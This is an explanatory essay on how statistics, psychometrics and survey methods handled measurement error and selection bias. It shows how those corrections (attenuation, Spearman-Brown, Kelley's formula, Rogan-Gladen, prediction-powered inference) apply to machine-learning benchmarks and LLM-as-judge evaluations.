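# What machine learning relearned from statistics and social science about measurement and selection bias

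## Which fields met these problems before machine learning did?

Measurement error is the gap between a recorded score and the average that repeated measurement would settle on. Selection bias is error that arises because the way cases entered the data is related to what someone wants to estimate. Both affect machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs by fitting them to recorded examples, but both are much older. Insurers, examiners, census officials and economists ran into them in their practical work between the early nineteenth century and the 1970s, and they left definitions and formulas that computer scientists have since borrowed or derived again.

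### Four jobs that depended on imperfect data

A life insurance office has to fix a premium today for a death that may be forty years off, so it needs death rates by age. British offices at first took these from the burial records of towns, first Northampton and then, from the 1820s, Carlisle. But policyholders differ from townspeople in general, because they have chosen to apply and a doctor has passed them as fit. By 1869 twenty firms had pooled their registers into a table of more than 130,000 insured men, which showed how much the doctor's approval mattered. At age 35, men in their first year of insurance died at 49% of the rate of men of the same age who had held a policy for five years or more (Seal, 1959, *A Statistical Review of the Evidence for the Existence of Temporary Selection*). An average over all insured men of 35 therefore depended on how many of them had just joined.

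Actuaries responded with separate "select" tables for recent entrants and an "ultimate" table that left out the first five years. In *On the Construction and Use of a Series of Select Mortality Tables*, Sprague reported that practical actuaries generally agreed the benefit of selection had worn off by then. Seal later doubted that it lasted even that long. He tested 38 published sets of mortality records and found a significant difference between the fourth and fifth years in four of them, while chance alone would produce about two. He argued that part of the older evidence came from grouping ages into five-year bands, which makes mortality seem to rise with time since purchase when it does not. Higham pointed out in 1851 that selection also occurred as healthy policyholders gradually withdrew, and buyers of annuities, which pay out for as long as the buyer lives, selected themselves for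 long life.

Psychometrics, the statistical study of mental tests, grew out of examining people for jobs and school places. Written examinations for officials go back about two thousand years in China, and Britain introduced them for its Indian civil service in 1833. The theory came much later. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace it from Francis Galton's correlation coefficient of 1888 to the papers of Charles Spearman, a British psychologist who showed in 1904 how errors in two tests weaken the observed correlation between them. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, dates the start of classical test theory to that demonstration and its culmination to a systematic treatment by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick in 1968. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to argue that a test measures what it is meant to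 measure. By then, mass testing was decades old. The US Army's psychologists had examined 1,726,966 men around the First World War, and American schools had given group intelligence tests to more than three million students in the school year 1922–23.

Survey sampling had to describe a whole population from a few of its members. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, director of Norway's statistical bureau, presented a survey on a proposed retirement and sickness insurance scheme. His enumerators were to fill in 120,000 forms in towns, streets and rural districts that he had picked to make the sample resemble the whole country. *The rise of survey sampling* (Bethlehem, 2009) describes the hostile reception, including the Bavarian statistician von Mayr telling colleagues not to calculate where they could observe. Nobody could work out how accurate the estimates from Kiaer's method were. Arthur Bowley of the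 University of London showed in 1906 that choosing people at random, with equal chances, solves this problem. The International Statistical Institute accepted both methods in 1925, but in 1934 Jerzy Neyman used Italian census data to show how inaccurate a hand-picked sample could be. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson proved that the chances need not be equal, so long as each is known and above zero. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* recounts how R. M. Royall and colleagues challenged inference from random selection in the 1970s and proposed relying on statistical models of the population instead.

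Bethlehem contrasts two views of how chance enters data. Nineteenth-century statisticians such as Adolphe Quetelet thought observations were scattered around a true value, so chance came from measurement. Bowley and Neyman treated each person's answer as fixed, so chance came from selecting whom to ask. Test theory kept Quetelet's view. Both measurement and selection can introduce errors into a dataset, and correcting one kind does not correct the other.

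Economists had the least control of anyone, because they could seldom run experiments or choose their cases. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote a monograph on this problem in 1944. Hoover (2012), in *Haavelmo's Reception*, notes that some historians credit it with founding econometrics as a separate discipline, and Boumans (2010), in *The Problem of Passive Observation*, reads it as a strategy for measurement outside the laboratory. Haavelmo described economists as "passive observers" of experiments that nature runs. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, explain that an experimenter can hold other influences constant and study y = f(x), while an observer has to study y = f(x, a, b, c, …), recording the other influences and allowing for them statistically. This works only for influences that varied during the period recorded. The effect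 of a cause that stayed constant can't be estimated from the records, however much it would matter if somebody changed that cause. In the 1970s James Heckman studied samples in which outcome data exist only for some people, and in 1976 Robert Lucas warned that estimated relations may shift once a government acts on them, an argument now called the Lucas critique.

### Supervised learning and its resemblance to a test

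Much of machine learning is supervised learning. The developer starts with examples, each of which pairs some inputs with a label, the recorded answer. The inputs might describe a loan application and the label might record whether the borrower repaid. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and training is a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the outputs come close to the labels. In symbols, given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training looks for the formula f that makes the average penalty

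(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

as small as possible, where L grows with the size of the mistake.

The examples used to fit a model form the training set. A flexible model can memorize them, so developers keep some examples back as a held-out test set and compute the error there. This error estimates how the model will do on new cases, provided they come from the same source and are labeled in the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which many developers use to compare their systems.

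Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) point out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that a mental test has nearly the same structure as a machine learning model. A test score is usually the sum of the item scores, perhaps weighted, which is a simple linear model. The paper uses R for the score from either a test or a model, and Y for the outcome it should predict.

| Mental test | Supervised model |
|---|---|
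| Item (a question) | Feature (one of the inputs) |
| A person's response to the item | The feature's value for that case |
| Scoring rule | Fitted formula |
| Score | Prediction |
| Criterion | Label |

In psychometrics, the criterion is the outcome a test is meant to predict, such as later grades or success in a job. A test and its criterion correspond to a machine learning model and the outcome it predicts, so much of the mathematics applies to machine learning unchanged, including most of what psychologists wrote about fair selection between 1966 and 1976.

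The comparison between testing and machine learning is imperfect. Test designers write items to measure a particular ability, while developers often use whatever features their records contain. The roles also reverse with benchmarks. When a bank's model scores borrowers, the model is the test and the borrowers are the test-takers. When a developer runs a language model on a benchmark of mathematics problems, the benchmark is the test and the model is the test-taker. Psychometric results apply to the model's output in the first case and to its published score in the second.

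### A hiring test and its faults

Suppose a firm gives 1,000 applicants a 100-question test that is supposed to measure problem-solving ability. It hires 200 of them and, a year later, records a supervisor's rating of each hire's work. The test score is meant to predict the rating, so the rating is the criterion. A developer training a model on the same records would call it the label.

Each applicant sat the test once. On another day, with different questions of the same kind, the same person would have scored a little higher or lower. Classical test theory writes the observed score X as

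X = T + E

where T is the true score, the average that the person would get over repeated testing under the same conditions, and E is the error on this occasion. Traub adds the two conditions from which the basic theorems follow: errors have no correlation with true scores, and the error in one measurement is independent of the error in another. Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

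reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Suppose the variance of the observed scores is 100, of which 80 comes from true scores and 20 from error. The reliability is then 0.8, which most people would consider respectable. But if two applicants score 70 and 73, and true scores and errors both follow a normal curve, there is still about one chance in three that the applicant with 70 has the higher true score. A firm that sets its cutoff between them is partly guessing, and it can't tell how much from the scores alone.

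More questions would shrink that error but would not fix a different fault. Suppose the questions are wordy and the time is short. Fast readers then do well every time they sit the test, so their advantage is part of T and counts toward reliability. The firm wanted to measure problem-solving ability, which is a construct, an attribute that people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. The true score reflects whatever the test consistently measures, which may differ from that construct. *Thorndike and Wood* quotes Wood, an early writer on objective tests, who already saw that a scale could be "very objective" and still miss the facts it was built to measure.

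*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) uses height to make the same point. Readings from an unbiased ruler average out to a person's real height. Heights on dating websites are biased upward because both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more. Averaging a thousand such profiles gives a very stable estimate that is still too high.

The remaining problem is that only 200 of the 1,000 people have ratings. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Robert Guion, writing on employment testing in 1966, recognized that an employer can observe success or failure only after selection, and can never observe the probability of success that should guide the choice. The missing ratings would do little harm if the firm had hired by lottery. Suppose instead that it hired 180 people with high scores and 20 low scorers who had impressed a manager at interview, and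 that those 20 worked as well as everyone else. The files would then show no relation between score and performance, and an analyst might advise dropping the test. That conclusion would suffer from selection bias, because the 20 were hired for something the test had missed, and their performance is little evidence about the hundreds of low scorers the firm turned away.

A held-out test set gives only limited protection against these faults. Suppose the firm trains a model on 150 of its 200 files and checks it on the other 50. Random error in the scores or ratings will lower the measured accuracy, but so would a weak link between the answers and the work, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which is responsible. If supervisors also favor fast readers, a model that rewards reading speed will pass the check easily. All 50 files also belong to people the firm hired, so the check can't show how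 well the model predicts for people it didn't hire.

### Interpreting a quantity and predicting one

How much these problems matter depends on what the number is for. Researchers in the older fields mostly wanted to interpret a quantity. Spearman studied correlations between tests to find out what intelligence was, and Haavelmo wanted relations that would still help someone considering a reform. Machine learning developers have mostly wanted to predict, so they judge a formula by its error on new cases, and its output needs no further meaning.

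The division is rough. Actuaries were predicting deaths, and much early mass testing was used to select personnel. Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon, who published the first widely used intelligence scale in France in 1905, worked in a way a machine-learning engineer would recognize. They tried out many small tasks and kept those that separated older children from younger ones. They also wrote that their scale did not, strictly speaking, measure intelligence.

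A test that reflects reading speed may do no harm if a firm only wants to forecast ratings among applicants like those it has already hired. It becomes a problem when someone labels the score "problem-solving ability", or uses it for a job or a group of applicants where reading speed and good work are no longer correlated. A predictive system can come to be used in these ways without anyone deciding that it should. In 2021, Jacobs and Wallach found that measurement modeling, the practice of stating and testing the assumptions that link a construct to the data, was "largely missing" from computer science. Their examples include scores that school districts use to judge teachers' effectiveness and scores that American courts use to judge defendants' risk of reoffending. Predictive formulas produce both kinds of score, and officials treat both as measurements of a person.

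## What does random error in a measurement do, and how can it be corrected?

The firm in the hiring example wants to know how strongly problem-solving ability correlates with good work, but its test scores and supervisors' ratings both contain random error. Spearman's 1904 formula shows how much such error lowers a correlation.

### Attenuation

The test score is again X = T + E. Write the rating in the same way as Y = U + F, with true score U and error F. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). They do add to the variances. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

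r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × [sd(T) / sd(X)] × [sd(U) / sd(Y)].

Reliability is Var(T) / Var(X), so each bracket is the square root of a reliability:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the test has a reliability of 0.8, and the ratings, which come from one busy supervisor, have a reliability of 0.5. The product of the two reliabilities is 0.4, and its square root is about 0.63. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.63 gives the correlation the firm will observe, about 0.38. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Udny Yule gave a short proof in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* and warned that collecting more observations alone doesn't remove the difference between the true and observed correlations.

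Dividing 0.38 by 0.63 recovers the 0.6. The firm should probably correct only for the error in the ratings, because it cares about good work rather than good ratings but will have to hire on the noisy test score. The relevant figure is then 0.6 × √0.8, or about 0.54.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of reliability. If the firm estimated the reliability of the ratings at 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would get a corrected correlation of 0.77, and low enough estimates would give a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Correlated errors in the two measures are a worse problem. If supervisors had seen the test scores before rating people, a lucky score would raise the rating too. The observed correlation could then be higher than the true one, and the correction would raise it further.

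### Error in an input and error in an outcome

Economists more often want a slope: how much does the rating rise for each extra point of ability? Suppose the rating is a + bT plus unrelated influences, and the firm fits a line to the recorded score X because it can't see T. The least-squares slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = b × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = b × reliability of X.

If a point of ability is really worth half a rating point, a test with a reliability of 0.8 gives a slope of 0.4. Error in the rating, by contrast, leaves both Cov(T, Y) and Var(T) alone, so the slope is still right on average. The points scatter more widely around the line, which makes the estimate less precise, but a larger sample makes up for that. With error in the input, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of 0.4.

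When a regression has several inputs, random error in one can also bias the coefficients of inputs that are measured well. Suppose graduates of a famous university have more ability on average, and the university makes no other difference to their work. A regression of their work quality on noisy test scores and university attended will still give the university a positive coefficient, because attendance is correlated with ability that the test missed. An analyst could easily mistake this for an effect of the teaching.

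Some measurement error does not shrink a slope. Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1950 that the result depends on whether the error is unrelated to the true value or to the recorded one. If an epidemiologist assigns every worker in a job the average dust exposure for that job, the errors are unrelated to the recorded value, and the estimated slope of a linear relationship is still correct on average.

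The shrunken slope is the right one for pure prediction. A high score is partly luck, and the person who got it will tend to score lower next time, so a forecast based on the recorded score should allow for that. A developer whose model will always receive the same noisy inputs has nothing to correct. But if the noise changes, the old slope will be wrong. For example, if the firm switches to a shorter test with a reliability of 0.6, the best slope falls to 0.3 and the old formula gives scores too much weight.

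Noisy inputs cause a further problem for flexible models, because noise flattens curved relations more than straight ones. Suppose the true score T and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let ρ be the reliability of the measured score X. The best estimate of T from X is then ρX, and the best estimate of T² is ρ²X² plus a constant. Noise therefore multiplies the coefficient of a linear term by ρ and that of a quadratic term by ρ². At a reliability of 0.5, the linear coefficient falls to half its true value and the quadratic coefficient to a quarter.

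Jacobucci and Grimm argue in *Machine Learning and Psychological Research* that measurement error explains why machine learning has done much less well in psychology's more traditional areas than with biological and genetic variables. In their simulations, whether a machine-learning algorithm or an ordinary regression performed better depended on the quality of measurement, regardless of sample size. This shows that error can keep a flexible model from detecting nonlinear relations but, as they acknowledge, not that such relations exist. Linear relations would have produced the same disappointing results. Better measurement would help to decide between the two explanations, since a flexible model should gain from it only if there are nonlinear relations to find.

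### Longer tests and repeated runs

The usual remedy for random error is to measure again and average. Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for this in 1910. If a test grows to k times its length with questions of the same kind, the variance from true scores grows by k², because every part reflects the same true score. The variance from errors grows only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. So if the original reliability is ρ,

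new reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Using two supervisors instead of one would raise the reliability of the hiring firm's ratings from 0.5 to 0.67. Four would raise it to 0.8, and eight only to 0.89. With four, the firm would observe a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.38. The formula assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent, so if they discuss the new hire with each other, reliability will improve less than it predicts.

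The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. A language model that answers 60% of 100 independent questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), nearly 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about ten points either way. Language models also generate text partly at random, so they can pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many evaluators therefore run each problem several times.

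Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each under each of two prompts. For N problems and R runs, the variance of the average score is

(1/N) × (σ² + μ/R),

where σ² is the variance between problems in the model's chance of passing and μ is the average variance between runs on the same problem. More runs shrink only the second term, and that term was small to begin with. On average a model passed or failed about 80% of the problems on all five attempts. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most erratic one. Adding problems shrinks both terms, much as adding questions does in the Spearman-Brown formula. These figures come from a setting with fairly little randomness in the models' word choice,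 and repetition would probably be worth more at a higher one.

It is also a mistake to treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent observations. Zhou and colleagues found that the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems of this kind, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about these 99 problems alone. With proper intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbors in the ranking. They say that the statistics are old. Psychometricians call this way of splitting up variance generalizability theory, and Evan Miller had already brought clustered standard errors to language-model evaluations in 2024. The 2026 work adds measured values for a code benchmark and a reason to run each problem two or three times anyway, which is that one run isn't enough to estimate the size of the second term.

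### Errors in the answer key

These calculations treat the recorded answers as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people review them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors.

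Random errors in an answer key mostly shrink the gaps between models' benchmark scores, much as attenuation shrinks a correlation. If a share e of the answer key is wrong, and a model never matches the wrong key by luck, a model with true accuracy a scores a(1 − e). With 6.49% errors, a perfect model would score 93.5%, and a true gap of two points between models would look like 1.9. The order would not change on average. Northcutt and colleagues found that removing or correcting the bad labels did not affect the ranking of models. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of a medical benchmark, dropping 125 faulty questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by breaking one tie. Ties are common at the top of a mature benchmark, though. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on programs that identify which meaning of a word a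 sentence uses, warns that wrong labels decide the order once the leading systems are within a point of each other.

Scattered errors are the mild case. When a benchmark becomes too easy, its builders often keep only the items that current models fail, and a model "fails" an item with a wrong label no matter how good it is. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using two independent relabelings of its 50,000 validation images. By the main relabeling, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. If s is the share of all images that survive a screen and c is the share of mislabeled images that survive it, then

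share mislabeled among survivors = 11.1% × c / s.

All 66 standard classifiers failed on 1,892 images, or 3.8% of the set, and 61% of those images had wrong labels. That works out to about a fifth of all the mislabeled images in the set, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. Only 11% of the 1,892 images were the kind wanted for a hard benchmark, which are correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no model named the right class.

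Guo found that 32% of the ImageNet pictures in the ImageNet-Hard benchmark had no correct label among their accepted answers. Yet scoring models strictly against the relabeled classes changed the best model's accuracy by only one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. The best model gained some credit but also lost some, because under the old answer key it had received credit for naming objects that weren't in the picture.

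Code benchmarks grade a model's solution with automated checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly checks that rejected working solutions. That rate applies only to the often-failed tasks they audited, and the faulty tasks they found make up about 16% of the full set of 500. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some of its checks were too strict, and others accepted incomplete solutions.

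An auditor who checks only the items that models fail will miss those where the models match a wrong answer key. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a hint of this in one reward model, a system that scores the answers of other models. When the audit had identified a label as wrong, this reward model agreed with the label 78% of the time, while comparable models agreed 38% of the time. Land suggests that it may have trained on the benchmark or been tuned to it too closely.

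### Raters who disagree

Most answer keys start with people, and people disagree. The simplest check is to have two of them rate the same items and count how often they agree, but chance alone produces a lot of agreement. If each rater passes 90% of answers, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if both choose at random. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

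If the two raters agree on 85% of answers, κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor.

Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both judge every item. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes two alternatives, Fleiss' kappa for a panel of constant size whose members may change, and Krippendorff's alpha for when ratings are missing or the scale has an order. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the share among all such papers may differ. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because two raters who share a mistaken rule will agree perfectly. Kappa can also fall simply because nearly all the items belong in one category.

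Kappa measures how much the raters agree as a group, but not how reliable each one is. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a model that estimates each rater's reliability, and illustrated it with several anesthetists' judgments of whether patients were fit for surgery. The model assumes that each item has an unknown true category and each rater has unknown error rates. The method starts from something like a majority vote, uses it to estimate how often each rater is wrong, recomputes the probable answers with more weight on the better raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

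Suppose half of all answers are good. One rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, on good and bad answers alike. If the accurate rater passes an answer and the other two fail it, the odds that it is good are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1, so the model labels it good even though most raters failed it.

Computer scientists took up the model when online marketplaces let them buy thousands of cheap labels from strangers. In 2008 Rion Snow and colleagues collected labels for language tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and adjusted for individual workers' errors, following Dawid and Skene. In 2010 Vikas Raykar and colleagues estimated the raters' error rates while training a classifier on their labels. Every version assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true category is given. If most raters are misled by the same question,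 the model will treat their shared mistake as the truth and underestimate the accuracy of those who answered correctly.

Language models share mistakes. The medical audit in *From Small to Large* included 94 questions that no model answered according to the key and on which at least eight of the twelve models agreed on another answer. The audit found fault with the question or its key in 59 of these, and upheld the key over the models' common answer in the other 35. The auditor was itself a language model, so this split is uncertain.

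### Estimating a rate from a fallible judge

Often nobody needs to know which particular answers are right, only how many. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect test. A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. For a judge of answers, sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes and specificity the share of bad ones it fails. If a share θ of answers is good, the judge will pass

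observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for θ in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 40% of answers. The true rate of good answers is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. Of 1,000 answers, 286 are good and the judge passes 257 of them, but it also passes 143 of the 714 bad ones. The direction of the bias depends on the true rate, so this judge would overestimate any system that is right less than two thirds of the time and underestimate any system that is right more often.

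The formula has since appeared in computer science under other names. In the 2000s George Forman worked on what became known as quantification, estimating how many cases fall into a category rather than classifying each one correctly. Forman's "adjusted count" is (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate). Since the false positive rate is 1 − specificity, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists it as the "noisy hypothesis testing" estimator.

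Developers now routinely use one language model to grade another's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the 1978 formula to such judges, along with a confidence interval from a 2014 paper on disease surveys. Estimating a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires people to label a calibration set of answers that the judge has also graded. The paper tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot responses. The method reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

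Someone with human labels can use them to correct the judge or can simply average them and skip the judge. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of the same labels. Their result implies that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the corrected judge to beat the simple average, even when the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, though a small model was good enough on an easier benchmark.

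### Prediction-powered inference and double sampling

Machine-learning researchers have developed another correction, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average score on the large set of answers and subtracts the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed the human labels in the calibration set. In the example, the judge passes 40% of all answers. If its pass rate on a randomly sampled calibration set is 11 percentage points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is again 29%.

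Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, in which they take a cheap measurement on many cases and an expensive one on a random few. Neyman wrote about it in 1938, and in 1970 Aaron Tenenbein worked out a version for yes-or-no data with misclassification. For an average, prediction-powered inference is what survey statisticians call a difference estimator. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ chosen to minimize the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. This is close to the regression estimator in survey statistics. Prediction-powered inference is more general than these estimators because it accepts predictions from any model and covers quantities other than averages.

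In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) connected both lines of work to the statistics of missing data, because human labels exist for the calibration set and are missing at random everywhere else. They proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in this setting.

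The proof assumes that the calibration answers are drawn at random. Suppose they instead came from an easier collection in which 60% were good. The judge would pass 62% of them, so prediction-powered inference would subtract two points from the observed 40% and estimate 38%, when the truth is 29%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 29%, because it works with an unrepresentative calibration set as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the collection being measured. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for anyone who can draw a random sample. Researchers who have only an old calibration set must use Rogan-Gladen and hope the error rates carry over.

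### When the corrections fail

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better than guessing the judge is. The closer it is to zero, the more an error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity changes the corrected rate. The effect is substantial even in the example, where the denominator is 0.7. A specificity estimated from 50 bad answers has a standard error of about 0.06, and lowering or raising the specificity by that much changes the corrected rate to 22% or 34%. If the observed rate is lower than the false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number.

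A judge's results are also hard to correct when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. It detected roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and on one batch of conversations it reported none. If such a judge never raises a false alarm, the correction formula divides zero by the judge's sensitivity and returns zero. The paper concludes that without separate human data, a result of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate.

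Error rates can also change from one set of cases to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity at 0.871 and its specificity at 0.968, and used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs of comments. Their calibration set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so they assumed that the error rates held for those pairs, which they call plausible but untested. Guo tested a similar assumption and found that it failed. Two language models looked for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, another benchmark of images that defeat classifiers. After correction with error rates from other ImageNet pictures, the models' reports implied that at most 3% of the labels were wrong. A person who labeled a sample without seeing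 the models' output found that 10% were wrong, and the models had jointly caught only one of the 14 errors in that sample.

Comparisons between systems are even more fragile. Suppose two systems are each right half the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second, whose wrong answers sound more convincing. The judge passes 55% of the first system's answers and 60% of the second's. Correcting both with the first system's error rates gives 50% and 57%, which widens the gap even though the systems are equally accurate. Epidemiologists call error rates that differ between groups differential misclassification. A judge with this weakness will also favor the same system on every benchmark it grades, which makes the benchmarks agree more than they should.

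*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one LLM judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
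| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made a wrong answer worse while still making it look certain. Using separate error rates for each system gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates for each system before trusting any comparison. This requires new human labels for every system, which loses much of the reduction in labeling that made a shared calibration set attractive.

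All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. In the ImageNet data, Guo found that for 14% of the images, the two relabelings disagreed about whether the original label was right. The share of original labels counted as wrong is 11.1% under the first relabeling and 15.7% under the second. A judge would get different error rates depending on which set of human labels it was calibrated against.

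## Why do cases chosen for a noisy score disappoint later?

Random errors tend to cancel over a whole set of cases, but not among those picked for high scores, because a score is more likely to be high when its error is positive. A second measurement brings new errors that average zero, so the scores of the chosen cases fall back toward the average of the whole set. Cases picked for low scores rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and people often mistake it for the effect of something that happened between the two measurements.

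### Galton's heights and Kelley's formula

Francis Galton described the effect in 1886, using the heights of 928 adult children and their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, and averaged each pair of parents. Tall parents had children who were taller than average, but less so than the parents. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, points out that tall children also have parents who are, on average, less tall than they are, so the effect is statistical rather than genetic. If two measurements have a similar spread and are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other.

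Senn also simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people, measured twice with no treatment in between. The overall average stayed near 90. A clinic that called back only the 285 people with high first readings would have seen their average fall by more than 2 points, and would have missed everyone whose pressure had risen from normal to high. An untreated control group reveals the mistake, because its readings fall too. Senn thinks regression to the mean is a very plausible explanation for the placebo effect, since patients usually enter a trial only after an extreme reading.

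Paul Cohen's 1995 textbook *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence* warned computer scientists about this problem. Its section on *Regression Effects* describes a hypothetical researcher who runs a program on 100 problems, modifies it, and saves money by testing the new version on only the ten problems where the old one did worst. If chance affects the scores, they will probably improve even if the modification did nothing. Rerunning the old version on the same ten problems would show how much of the improvement to discount.

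The American psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for how far a score should be expected to fall back:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean.

The line that best predicts the true score from the observed score has a slope equal to the test's reliability. If the applicants in the hiring example average 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, someone who scores 85 has an estimated true score of 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80. Suppose the firm hires the top 200 of its 1,000 applicants on their scores alone, and the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10. The hires will average about 74 on that test, but would average about 71 if they took a second one.

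Kelley's estimates are closer to the true scores on average than the raw scores are. In this example, the typical error falls from about 4.5 points to 4. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, lists their drawbacks. The estimates are biased for individuals. An applicant whose true score is 85 would get an estimate of 80, on average, no matter how many times the firm repeated the procedure. The estimates also depend on the choice of group, so in principle a person has a different estimate for every group they belong to. Using separate group means can change the ranking of people from different groups.

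### Matching two groups on a noisy score

Thorndike (1942), in *Regression fallacies in the matched groups experiment*, warned psychologists about a consequence for research design. Suppose a researcher wants to compare teaching methods in two schools whose pupils average 90 and 110 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. To make the comparison fair, the researcher picks pupils from both schools who scored exactly 100. Kelley's formula gives different estimates for them:

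- lower-scoring school: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98
- higher-scoring school: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = 102.

The pupils from the lower-scoring school were probably a little lucky, and those from the other school a little unlucky. On a second test they will differ by about four points even if nobody has taught them anything. In general,

expected gap = (1 − reliability) × difference between the group means.

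Adding more pupils won't shrink this gap, and neither will closer matching on scores, since the scores already match perfectly. Matching on Kelley's estimates would help. It would pair a pupil who scored 102.5 in the weaker school with one who scored 97.5 in the stronger school, because both have an estimated true score of 100.

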